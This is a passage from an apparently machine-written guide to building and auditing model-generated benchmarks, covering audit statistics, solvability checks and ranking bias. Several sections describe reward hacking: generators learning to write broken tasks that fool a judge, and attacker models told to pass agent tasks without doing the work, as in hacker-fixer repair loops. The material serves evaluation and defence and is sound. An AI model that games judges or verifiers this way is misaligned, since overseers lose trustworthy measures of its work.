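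Changes in output length are a less reliable warning. In Zhou's Gemma runs, outputs grew longer when approval inflated, but the wrong answers that fooled the Qwen judge became shorter on average. The judge's own text can also be informative. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the solver learned to exploit it. The builder should also track topic counts, because a generator can settle on one kind of task while its tasks still pass both the judge and the hidden check.

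The following invented loop shows how judged scores and hidden-check scores can diverge. In each round, the generator writes 1,000 drafts, and people label 100 of the drafts the judge passes.

| Round | Drafts the judge passes | Broken among 100 labelled | Estimated share of drafts that pass and are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 5 | 67% |
| 1 | 78% | 6 | 73% |
| 2 | 84% | 8 | 77% |
| 3 | 89% | 15 | 76% |
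| 4 | 93% | 27 | 68% |
| 5 | 96% | 41 | 57% |

The judge's pass rate rises every round, but the number of sound tasks per round (last column) rises only until round 2 and then falls, because the generator is learning to write broken tasks that pass. By round 5, the loop produces fewer sound tasks per round than it did before training, and two in five of the tasks that pass are broken.

The builder should write the stopping rule before the loop starts, because rising scores could later make them reluctant to stop. One reasonable rule is to pause if more than 10 of the 100 labelled tasks are broken, then label 200 more. If the true share of broken tasks is 5%, this rule causes a needless pause about 1% of the time. If the true share is 15%, it leads to a pause about 90% of the time. In this example, the loop pauses after round 3. If people then find 30 broken tasks among the extra 200, the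 total is 45 of 300, or 15%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 19%. The builder then stops the loop and goes back to the generator and tasks from round 2.

Small differences between rounds don't justify a decision. The counts for rounds 0 to 2 could easily come from the same underlying rate, so the table isn't evidence that round 2 is better than round 1. Choosing the round with the best hidden-check score also makes that score slightly too good, so the builder needs a new sample to estimate the round's true share of broken tasks.

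After stopping training, the builder can repair the judge and calibrate it on drafts from the failed rounds, which include examples that fooled it. Those examples can then no longer serve as a hidden check. Training should restart from the earlier generator, because the later one has learned to write tasks that exploit the old judge, and Zhou's results suggest it may fool a new judge too.

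## Checking the generated tasks by hand and by attack

During training, people label samples to decide whether the loop should continue. The finished benchmark needs a separate audit, because selecting for difficulty raises the share of broken tasks. A small team can do this audit, since two people can each check 150 tasks in about 50 hours if each task takes 20 minutes.

### An audit two people can run

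The builder starts by freezing the benchmark and drawing a random sample with a recorded seed, so nobody can later replace an awkward task. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading context, fixed its sample of 150 this way before annotation began.

A random sample may contain few of the hardest tasks, so the builder adds some that few or no solvers completed. As in calibrating the judge, the builder must then weight each group's result by the group's share of all the tasks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks are in the hardest group, and the auditors find faults in 14 of 70 tasks from that group and 4 of 80 from the rest. The estimated fault rate for all 1,000 tasks is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%, or 8%, whereas pooling the two samples would wrongly give 12%. The builder should also report the 20% rate, because the hardest tasks often determine the order of the best models.

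The auditors should have had no part in building the tasks. They work separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, the solve rate or each other's notes. Each auditor attempts the task and writes down an answer, with any assumptions it required, before looking at the answer key. Someone who sees the key first may only check whether it looks plausible. In the earlier experiment on school mathematics, a model judge accepted far fewer wrong answers once it had to write its own answer first, and people may well do the same. Two annotators who could see the key checked each question in *MisleadQA*, and both passed it in 149 of 150 cases. This is weaker evidence that the keys are right than blind attempts would have given.

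The same precaution works for tasks built from source material. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned recordings of people's command-line sessions into tasks. Before seeing each generated task, auditors read the recording and wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to do.

After attempting the task, the auditor checks whether the answer key and scoring program would accept a correct answer. For *I-PTC* (2026), which tests agents on hand-written tasks, two authors looked for missing tie-breakers, hidden time-zone conventions and ambiguous default behaviour. Those checks would have caught the vague ferry question.

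The auditors should record fatal flaws separately from minor ones. A flaw is fatal if the scoring can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, or if the solver doesn't receive enough information to find the answer. Clumsy wording is usually a minor flaw. For multiple-choice questions, *BenchMarker* (2026) lists 19 writing flaws, such as vague terms and unsorted options. Some flaws on such a list can be fatal. For example, if the wording of the options gives away the right one, a solver can pass without knowing the answer.

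When auditors disagree, the team keeps their original judgments and then settles the case. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) had a third annotator decide disputed cases and discarded items that received three different labels. Auditors can also settle cases by discussion, but agreement measured afterwards doesn't show how consistently they applied the criteria. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which audited records of research agents at work, two annotators' kappa rose from 0.83 to 1.0 after they discussed their disagreements.

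### Published audits count different things

Four recent audits report how many generated tasks people corrected or accepted. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that serve simulated customers in various moods. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGenBench, which tests whether a model can turn a code repository or a long document into reusable instructions. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates programming problems to train models, not to compare them. The fourth audit covers *TerminalWorld*.

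| Audit | What was generated | Selected for difficulty? | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Customer-service tasks | Not systematically, but reviewers made 23 tasks harder | An error in the reference solution | 101 corrected, 580 in the final benchmark |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tasks based on repositories and documents | Yes | Failing any of five criteria, including moderate difficulty | 187 of 678 accepted (27.6%) |
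| Wu and colleagues | Programming problems with solutions and tests | Aimed at hard problems, but dropped those GPT-5 failed completely | A wrong reference solution | 87.3% of 150 correct |
| Chu and colleagues | Command-line tasks | No, apart from dropping trivial recordings | Drifting from the recorded user's purpose | 136 of 150 faithful (90.7%) |

SkillGenBench's reviewers also rejected tasks that were too easy or whose tests covered too little, and they sent repairable tasks back for revision, so its low acceptance rate doesn't mean that 72% of its candidates were broken. In *TerminalWorld*, a task could be solvable and correctly scored and still count as faulty, for example because it kept a minor step of the recording and lost the main goal.

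Singh and colleagues describe a manual review of all 580 final tasks, but also say that 884 candidates went to manual review. The 101 corrections are 17% of 580 or 11% of 884.

These choices can change the pass rate considerably. In a hypothetical set of 100 candidates, 10 have wrong keys, 30 are sound but too easy, and 60 are sound and hard enough. The pass rate is 90% if the audit checks only for wrong keys, and 60% if it also requires moderate difficulty. If an automatic screen first removes half of the candidates with wrong keys, about 95% of the rest have correct keys. The generator is the same in all three cases, so comparing published rates is a poor way to tell which generator writes better tasks.

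Audits find faults that automatic checks miss. In *GroundAct* (2025), which tests whether agents act sensibly in simulated environments, reviewers rejected 286 of 1,804 scenarios that had already passed automatic validation.

### What a sample of 150 can show

Wu and colleagues found that 15 of their 150 sampled problems were not well defined. The best estimate for the whole collection is therefore 10%, but another random sample would probably have given a slightly different count. If auditors find a share $\hat p$ of faulty tasks in a sample of $n$, the Wilson method gives an approximate 95% interval of

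$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 15 faults in 150, the interval runs from about 6% to 16%. A sample four times as large with the same fault rate would narrow it to about 8% to 13%.

Small differences between audits can therefore be due to chance. The 19 wrong solutions in *X-Coder*'s sample give an interval of 8% to 19%, and the 14 unfaithful tasks in *TerminalWorld*'s sample give an interval of 6% to 15%. Even if the two audits had counted the same kind of fault, these samples wouldn't show which collection had the lower fault rate.

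An audit can find no faults even when some tasks are broken. If a share $p$ of the tasks is broken, the chance that a random sample of 150 contains only sound ones is $(1-p)^{150}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 2%, so a benchmark of 1,000 tasks could contain 20 broken ones and pass the audit. In general, if $n$ sampled tasks show no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the same 5% threshold. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 tasks without a fault.

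These figures are for a benchmark much larger than the sample. If the benchmark has only 300 tasks, auditing half of them and finding 15 faults narrows the interval to about 7% to 14%. With a benchmark that small, auditing every task may be simpler.

The intervals also don't account for faults that the auditors miss. If auditors catch 80% of fatal flaws, an observed rate of 10% means a true rate of about 12.5%. The builder can estimate the catch rate by mixing a few tasks with known faults into the sample, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

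Correcting the sampled tasks does not fix the others. If 15 of 150 sampled tasks are broken and the benchmark has 1,000 tasks, about 85 broken ones probably remain among the 850 that nobody checked. The auditors should therefore look for causes that the broken tasks share. Wu and colleagues traced 94% of the wrong expected outputs in their sample to tests whose expected output was empty. A simple rule can find these tests throughout the collection, so the audit led to a repair far beyond the 150 sampled problems.

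### Proving that a task can be solved

When every model fails a task, reading it carefully is often not enough to tell whether it is hard or broken. The most direct way to prove that it can be solved is to have a person complete it with exactly the information and tools that a solver gets. Singh and colleagues had a person take the agent's place on selected tasks that their models had failed in every trial. The person completed the tasks with the same tools and the same kind of simulated customer.

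The scoring program should then score the person's work. If it rejects a correct result, the fault is in the scoring. If two people reach different but defensible results, the task is ambiguous. Reading the task and its answer key might not reveal either problem.

The time needed to check tasks by hand depends on how long they are. *ComponentBench* (2026) contains 2,910 model-written tasks that involve operating parts of web pages. A person completed every task twice, and the faster recordings average 4.8 seconds, so two passes take about eight hours of clicking. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), two people completed each of the 108 computer-use tasks, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. If the average is close to the median, the two passes would come to about 350 hours in total. A small team with long tasks should start with the ones that no solver completed.

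A reference run takes less effort. The builder stores a solution with the task, runs it in a fresh environment and requires it to pass every test. *TerminalWorld* does this for each task, which catches missing software and tests that are too rigid. But models wrote the instruction, extracted the solution from the recording and fitted the tests to the solution's results, so a run can pass even if the instruction leaves out something essential.

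*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), based on experience reviewing tasks for the benchmark Terminal Bench, warns about reference solutions that rely on hidden knowledge. For example, in a task about processing invoices that contain typing errors, the task writer's solution may use a matching method that suits the particular errors they planted, although nothing in the task points to that method. A fair solution first runs commands that reveal the problem and then fixes it. The sequencing task described earlier, in which the builder planted errors in molecular barcodes, raises the same concern.

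SkillGenBench's solvability check has a similar weakness. A model attempts each task using reference instructions that the system has improved with feedback from the task's own test cases. Success proves that the tests can be passed, but it is weaker evidence that the source document contains everything a solver needs, because the feedback may have added details to the instructions that the document lacks.

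When nobody has time to complete a task, failed attempts are the next best evidence. Bercovich recommends running a model in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. If every attempt fails a test for a requirement missing from the instruction, the task is unfair. In one case, though, the failures came from a weakness in the model, because GPT-5 kept opening an interactive text editor that it couldn't operate.

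### Tasks that can be passed without being done

Even when a task has been proven solvable, an agent may be able to pass it without solving it. If the scoring checks only for signs of success, an agent can produce those signs without doing the work. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route but whose scoring checks only the places along the way, so a driving route could also pass.

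Two runs that take little compute catch the worst faults in a task's tests. *TerminalWorld* requires every test to fail when nothing has been done in the environment, and at least one to fail after an incomplete version of the reference solution has run. These runs don't show whether an agent could deliberately find a way around the tests, so the builder also needs to attack the tasks.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) attacked 1,968 tasks from five existing benchmarks for command-line agents. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the task descriptions and told them to pass without doing the work. The models, which couldn't see the scoring code, succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

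A judge separated shortcuts from honest solutions, and the researchers checked the first 49 flagged tasks by hand and found no mistakes. Even if those 49 were a random sample, up to about 6% of the flags could still be wrong by the $3/n$ rule. The number of flagged tasks could also be too low, because the attackers may have missed weaknesses that a stronger model would find. The 16% comes from attackers instructed to cheat, so it doesn't mean that 16% of ordinary passes are false.

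The researchers then built a loop to repair the scoring, using three roles:

1. An attacker tries up to three times to pass without doing the task. If every attempt fails, the loop stops.
2. A fixer reads the successful attack and changes the verifier to reject it. If the attempt was actually an honest solution, the fixer leaves the verifier alone.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly under the new verifier. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the loop undoes the change and shows the failure to the fixer.

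The cycle runs for up to ten rounds, because closing one gap often leads the attacker to another. Before the cycle starts, the solver gets four attempts at the original task, and the researchers exclude the task if all four fail. The cycle therefore can't repair the hardest tasks, which a benchmark for new models needs most.

The repairs became more thorough when the attacker could read the scoring code, which no agent could do in a real evaluation, and when fixers working on different tasks shared their repairs. Sharing helps when tasks use the same scoring program, as they do in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code. Its final verifier runs the reference and submitted programs in separate processes and protects the timing measurements from interference.

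Gemini 3 Flash was both the attacker and the fixer during the repairs. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the results, with and without hints from published attacks.

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal Bench before | Terminal Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with published hints | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
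| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one of the 100 tasks in the benchmark's first level, but all 100 use the same scoring program. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate without hints also fell on KernelBench, from 61% to zero. The Terminal Bench figures cover 77 tasks that are more varied, and are probably a better guide to what someone building a mixed benchmark can expect.

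The last row for KernelBench does not show a serious failure that occurred along the way. To save time, Zhong and colleagues checked its repairs with a single stored solution instead of a solver model. That solution did not use a standard method of submitting code shown in the task instructions. The fixers blocked this method along with the attacks, and by the end of the loop the verifier rejected every honest attempt. The researchers then showed the fixer some of the rejected solutions and had it loosen the rules, which brought honest passes back to 98% without letting the attacks through.

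Honest passes on Terminal Bench fell by 11 percentage points even with a solver in the loop. In a task about debugging a regression model, for example, the fixer added a check on intermediate calculations that also rejects a legitimate variation in the method. In a generation loop that rewards solver failures, such a repair would make the task look harder and increase the generator's reward. The builder should save several different honest solutions, including those the auditors wrote, and rerun them after every repair.

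Weaknesses can also remain after an attacker stops finding them. When the KernelBench attacker couldn't read the scoring code and the fixers didn't share repairs, the loop stopped after two rounds, yet 52% of the attacks with published hints still worked. Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier, so the builder has to redesign or remove them. For example, one Terminal Bench task requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it, but inside the task's environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

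### When no available expert can solve the task

Some tasks will be too hard for anyone the builder can recruit, but their answers may still be much easier to check than to find. For example, a person can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. The proof checkers and slow exhaustive programs described earlier can also check answers without an expert who could solve the task.

Auditors can also have more help than the solver gets, such as the source documents, the full derivation of the answer and unlimited time. They can split a long derivation into small claims and check each one. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* broke 20 agent records into about 8,800 actions and claims. Each took 10 to 20 seconds to check, so one pass took an annotator 25 to 50 hours. The work is tedious, but it doesn't require someone who could have produced the whole record. However, an auditor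 who checks only the steps that are present can overlook a necessary step that is missing.

Model reviewers don't reliably catch this kind of fault either. *CARGO* (2026), a system for evaluating AI agents, had two copies of gpt-oss-120b review 40 items under written guidelines, with a third copy settling disagreements. The reviewers judged all 30 items of the other types correctly but caught only three of ten planted procedural faults, such as a deleted step or a swapped policy, even though the guidelines included a worked example of one. Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but only one of the 40 items went to the third copy, so the two reviewers mostly missed the same faults, and looking for disagreements between them would not have exposed most of the misses.

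A builder who has to rely on model reviewers should first plant faults in tasks of the same kind that people can solve, and measure how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers miss most of them, their approval of harder tasks is very weak evidence that those tasks are sound.

Tasks that nobody can solve or check should stay out of the main score. The builder can keep them in a second, clearly labelled set and publish its scores separately. When a later model produces a solution that people can verify, the task can move into the main benchmark. If the answer key for a task in the second set turns out to be wrong, the builder can correct it without revising published main scores.

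## Testing what the finished benchmark measures

A benchmark can rank models misleadingly even if an audit finds that every task is sound. Suppose two models each solve 700 of 1,000 sound tasks, and the builder keeps only the 300 that the first model failed. If the second model solved 150 of those, it scores 50% on the benchmark and the first model scores 0%, although they did equally well on the full set. If the builder had kept the second model's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

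### Chance failures and fresh runs

Part of this gap comes from bad luck. Suppose that, of the 1,000 original tasks, the first model always solves 600, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time. A single attempt at each task gives about 300 failures, 100 of them on tasks the model could have solved. If it attempts those 300 tasks again, it solves about 50, and its score rises from 0% to 17%. The new attempts remove the effect of luck, but the tasks it never solves make up 67% of the benchmark, compared with 20% of the original set.

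*MortarBench* (2026), which tests agents that process mortgage applications, measures how consistently models fail by asking each question with two different sets of documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after an error on the first as after a correct answer. For other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. The researchers conclude that most errors reflect consistent false beliefs. But the ratio can be high even when many failures are due to chance. In the invented example, it would be 11.7, even though a third of the failures were on tasks the model solves half the time.

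Leaderboards have a similar problem, because the top model's score is often partly due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction, which is to choose models on a random half of the tasks and score them on the other half. Fresh attempts separate selection from scoring in the same way.

### Several selecting models

Even with fresh attempts, a benchmark still reflects the real weaknesses of the model used to select its tasks. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this using four existing datasets and 18 models. They filtered each dataset with one model at a time, removing examples that simple classifiers could label correctly from that model's internal representations.

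Stronger filtering models generally left harder examples. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. But the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the model being tested, most models fell several places and none rose. The strongest filters also kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filtering model to measure how hard the resulting test is.

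Selecting with several models reduces the unfairness. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studies rules that keep a task only if few enough models on a panel solve it. A model's result affects whether a task is kept only when the other models' results leave the task exactly at the threshold. The builder then keeps the task if the model fails it and drops it if the model solves it. A model's own result in the selection step can therefore lower its score but can't raise it, as long as the builder scores the model on the same answers used for selection.

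With random panels of eight models, this penalty averaged 4.07 percentage points on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. It fell to 0.39 points on BigCodeBench with 96 models and to 1.03 on MMLU with 64. When the models voted with their answers to one BigCodeBench prompt format and Li scored their answers to another, about a third of the penalty remained.

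A panel's choice of tasks can also lower the scores of models related to its members, even if those models didn't vote. On BigCodeBench, Li compared panels of eight that had four members from one model line with panels that had only one. The line's other models scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks chosen by the panels with four. The effect is small, but it's a reason to choose held-out models from families that had no part in the selection.

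Selection can also make a ranking meaningless by lowering scores to the level of guessing. MMLU-Pro removed MMLU questions that at least five of eight models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest. On the MMLU questions it kept, 261 of 2,775 pairs of models changed order, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets of the same size. Most of the excess came from models scoring near 25%, the score expected from guessing. Among models scoring at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than expected by chance.

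### Testing held-out models

A builder can measure the selection penalty by leaving one model at a time out of the selection. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* for questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection with six models and scored the seventh on the questions those six selected.

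The published set contains every question from the six-model version, plus those that only the seventh model failed. Llama-3.3-70B was the only model to fail 191 of the questions, so its own failures lowered its score:

| Model | Score when it didn't take part in selection | Score on the published set |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.9% | 46.9% |

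The ranking of the models barely changed, but the penalty ranged from less than one point to six. Qwen3.8-27B, a model outside the pool, scored 1.2 points below the pool's average on the full set and 1.1 points above it on the published set. Huang and colleagues reasonably consider this bias small. However, their rule removed only the questions that all seven models answered correctly, and a loop that keeps the questions one solver fails would be much less fair to that solver.

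Difficulty also depends on when it is measured. The seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the published set, but within about six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range.

### Agreement with a trusted ranking

Builders can test what a benchmark measures by comparing its ranking of models with that of a trusted benchmark. Very low agreement suggests that the new benchmark measures something else or is mostly noise. Perfect agreement would make it redundant, except as a cheaper, fresher or harder replacement. A benchmark for a new skill should agree broadly with related tests and differ in ways its builder can explain. Wrong answer keys can also change a ranking, so disagreement alone isn't evidence that the benchmark measures something new.

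BenchMaker, a system that writes a benchmark from a short description of a skill, uses this test as one of ten quality criteria. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, published at that year's ACL conference, define them as follows:

| Criterion | Measure |
|---|---|
| Correct answer keys | Judge's score, corrected for bias |
| Relevance to the skill | Judge's score, corrected for bias |
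| Varied vocabulary | Entropy of word frequencies |
| Varied meaning | Average distance between embeddings |
| Varied model behaviour | How often models' results differ between two tasks |
| Accurate difficulty labels | Rank correlation with models' error rates |
| Difficulty of the hardest tasks | Models' average error rate on them |
| Effectiveness | Correlation with scores on a human-written benchmark |
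| Robustness | Correlation with scores after rewording the description |
| Efficiency | Money and time per task |

With GPT-4o mini as the generator, each task cost about half a cent. Across 21 models, scores on the generated benchmarks correlated with scores on MATH at 0.931, MMLU-Pro at 0.969 and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, at 0.946.

These correlations are high partly because the models ranged from phi-2, which is small and old, to the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. Almost any reasonable test would rank those two correctly. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested BenchMaker with other generators, a different set of models and only 50 tasks per subject, and found correlations between 0.65 and 0.79 with the same three benchmarks. Having fewer tasks explains some of the difference, since cutting the language benchmark from 500 tasks per subject to 125 in the ACL study lowered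 its correlation from 0.969 to 0.898.

A benchmark can be robust without being effective, giving repeatable scores that don't match those from a trusted benchmark. When Yuan and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o mini to write mathematics questions, rewording the request hardly affected the models' scores, and the correlation between the two versions was 0.989. But the correlation with scores on MATH, the trusted benchmark, was only 0.654.

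Repairing the answer keys also made the tasks appear easier. Two correction steps raised the judged correctness of the mathematics keys from 0.660 to 0.987, while the error rate on the hardest tasks fell from 54.8% to 43.4%. Later steps raised the error rate to 65.0% but somewhat reduced correctness.

### BenchMaker's correction for judge bias

BenchMaker's first two criteria depend on a judge, OpenAI's o3-mini. To check it for bias, Yuan and colleagues had it score tasks from MATH, which should nearly all be correct and relevant. Its scores varied with the task's difficulty, the task's length and the length of its own explanation. After they controlled for explanation length, the other two relationships were no longer significant. They think harder tasks lead to longer explanations, which give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

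They therefore fit a regression,

$$\text{score} = \beta_i + \beta_{\text{len}} \times \text{explanation length} + \epsilon,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the corrected score for generator $i$. They then shift the scale so that the human-written benchmark scores 1.

Suppose the judge gives human-written tasks an average of 0.97 with 300-word explanations, and generated tasks 0.91 with 500-word explanations. If each extra 100 words lowers the score by 0.02, length accounts for 0.04 of the gap. Correcting for length raises the generated tasks' average to 0.95, or 0.98 after the shift.

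The correction could hide real faults, because a judge may write more when it finds something wrong. In a manual check of 80 BenchMaker tasks, the researchers found wrong keys in three and confusing questions in another three, a fault rate of 7.5%. The judge flagged five tasks, including only three of those six. The corrected score for keys on the language benchmark was 1.032, slightly better than for the human-written one. This score is useful for comparing generators, but it doesn't measure the share of keys that are correct.

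### Comparing two models when some keys are wrong

Yuan and colleagues also give a formula for deciding whether one model really beats another on an imperfect benchmark. Let $K$ be the share of tasks with wrong keys and $\theta_A$ model A's accuracy on the remaining tasks. The formula assumes that both models match a wrong key with the same probability $p$. Model A's expected score is then

$$\pi_A = (1-K)\theta_A + Kp,$$

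and the same holds for model B. With $N$ tasks, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\pi_A-\pi_B}{\sqrt{[\pi_A(1-\pi_A)+\pi_B(1-\pi_B)]/N}},$$

using the observed scores for $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$. A value above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

If a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and 10% of them have wrong answer keys that each model matches 20% of the time, two models with true accuracies of 70% and 65% have expected scores of 65% and 60.5%. The $z$ statistic for that gap is 2.08, and the chance of a gap at least this large in this direction between equal models is about 1.9%.

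Wrong keys make a ranking less significant because they shrink the observed gap. The researchers infer that wrong keys have no effect on significance, since $K$ doesn't appear in the formula for $z$. With correct keys throughout, $z$ would be 2.39, and the benchmark with wrong keys would need about 1,300 tasks to match that.

The assumption of a shared $p$ is more serious. Without it, the expected gap is

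$$\pi_A-\pi_B=(1-K)(\theta_A-\theta_B)+K(p_A-p_B).$$

Suppose both models have a true accuracy of 65%, but model A wrote the answer keys and repeats its own mistakes. It matches 60% of the wrong keys, while model B matches 10%. A then scores 64.5% and B scores 59.5%, with $z = 2.31$. A's lead is statistically significant although the models are equally accurate, and adding more tasks of the same kind makes this false result more significant.

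Yuan and colleagues observed this problem in *Silencer*. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, then compared this ratio on a benchmark the model had written with the ratio on a human-written one. In mathematics, the ratio was an average of 0.103 higher on the models' own benchmarks. It was still 0.092 higher when the models supplied only the answer keys to human-written questions.

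The formula also treats the two models' results as independent, although both attempt the same tasks. A paired test is usually more sensitive because it uses only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. If A alone solves 145 tasks and B alone solves 100, $z$ is $45/\sqrt{245}$, or 2.9. A paired test doesn't fix biased keys, so the builder should still correct or remove wrong keys and compare the models again.

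### Changing the generator and the judge

A benchmark's ranking should stay the same when the generator, judge or random seed changes. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, all three translated them into English, and the model that wrote the texts judged the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first.

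Replacing the judge with an independent translation metric reduced this self-preference but didn't remove it. Claude's average advantage fell from 0.55 of a rank to 0.09. The preference was also much weaker when models wrote in English, possibly because they write more varied text in languages they know well. The researchers used the other models' rankings as their standard, so these figures measure disagreement with those models rather than with human readers.

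In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues raised BenchMaker's correlation with MATH from 0.786 to 0.939 by using several generators. They had the models paraphrase one another's questions and used the models' answers to correct the answer keys. They then combined the benchmarks, giving more weight to those that agreed with the combined ranking. This weighting could reinforce a mistake that most of the generators share.

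Extra judges may add little: Huang and colleagues found that two members of a three-judge panel approved 92% to 99% of everything they saw.

Small changes in scoring can have larger effects than any of these. Using the same model and civics questions, Huang and colleagues measured 20.8% accuracy when a program searched free text for an answer letter and 93.9% when they required a marked final answer. On another test, changing one placeholder character in the prompt raised a model's score from 58.2% to 83.9%. A builder should check how many answers the scoring program failed to read before interpreting a low score as a lack of skill.

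If the loop keeps replacing tasks, the builder also needs a fixed set for comparing scores over time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, developed proof-writing agents against a benchmark that became harder as they improved. On 244 problems that never entered the changing benchmark, the solve rate rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, while the best agent developed against an unchanging benchmark reached 32.0%. Lean checked the proofs, so these results don't depend on a judge.

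### The intended skill and real work

To test coverage, the builder can list the parts of the skill before generating tasks and have experts sort the finished tasks into those parts without seeing the generator's labels. Empty or overfull parts show that coverage is uneven. The experts should also note what else a task requires, such as obscure facts or an unusual file format.

A filter can change which skill a benchmark measures even if every task remains sound. Huang and colleagues first tried keeping only questions that models couldn't answer without the source article. This favored questions about registration fees and edition numbers, which test memory of the source more than knowledge of Taiwan, so they abandoned the filter.

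Models can also score well by using shortcuts, such as guessing from the answer options without seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered multiple-choice legal questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 got 20.4% right from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% right on the same test. The builder should repeat this test with each new model and publish the result beside the model's normal score.

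None of BenchMaker's ten criteria tests whether a benchmark predicts performance on real work. Testing this requires results from the work itself. A company could score 12 held-out models on a benchmark of invoice tasks, then have clerks count how many real invoices each model processes correctly. With only 12 models, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be close to zero. The company should also check whether the new scores predict the results better than existing benchmarks do, since strong models tend to do well on most tests.

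### Bloom: testing behaviour without answer keys

Behaviours such as flattery and sabotage have no answer key. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes tests for a behaviour the user specifies. One model invents scenarios, and another acts them out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any software tools. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

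Bloom uses its judge to score scenarios, not to train the model that writes them. The evidence for Bloom therefore concerns the validity of its tests and does not show whether the judge's scores would stay reliable if a generator were trained against them.

Gupta and colleagues had no answer keys, so they tested Bloom on models whose behaviour they already knew. They used instructions to give models ten unusual traits, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm, and ran 50 conversations each with the altered and normal versions. The judge couldn't see the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often as the altered one.

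This is good evidence that the tests respond to the intended behaviour. But the researchers gave the altered models the same trait description that Bloom used to design its scenarios. A trait that emerges from training may be subtler or appear in situations that the description doesn't suggest.

The researchers also labelled 40 conversations by hand. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 when Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had refined the judge's instructions using these models' earlier mistakes, so the figures may overstate how well the models agree with people. With only 40 conversations, the confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Rank correlation also can't detect a judge that is consistently too severe. If the judge adds a point to every score, the correlation stays the same, but every conversation that deserved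 a 6 now counts as showing the behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how stable the rankings of four Claude models were when they varied the settings of a test of self-preference. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and near 0 when they barely agree. It was 0.66 across different numbers of example conversations and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort for the models running the test. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every setting, so its position is better supported than the order of the other three.

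The results also depended on which model acted out the scenarios. For the trait of growing enthusiasm, the scores of altered and normal models differed by about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and by about six points when the other models did. A low score may mean that the model running the test failed to bring out the behaviour.

### Matching claims to evidence

A claim about a whole class of models needs more evidence than a claim about one task. The table lists the minimum evidence for each kind of claim.

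| Claim | Least evidence | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| This task is sound | A person or trusted program completes it with only the solver's information and tools. The scoring accepts different correct answers and rejects wrong ones. | A judge approves it |
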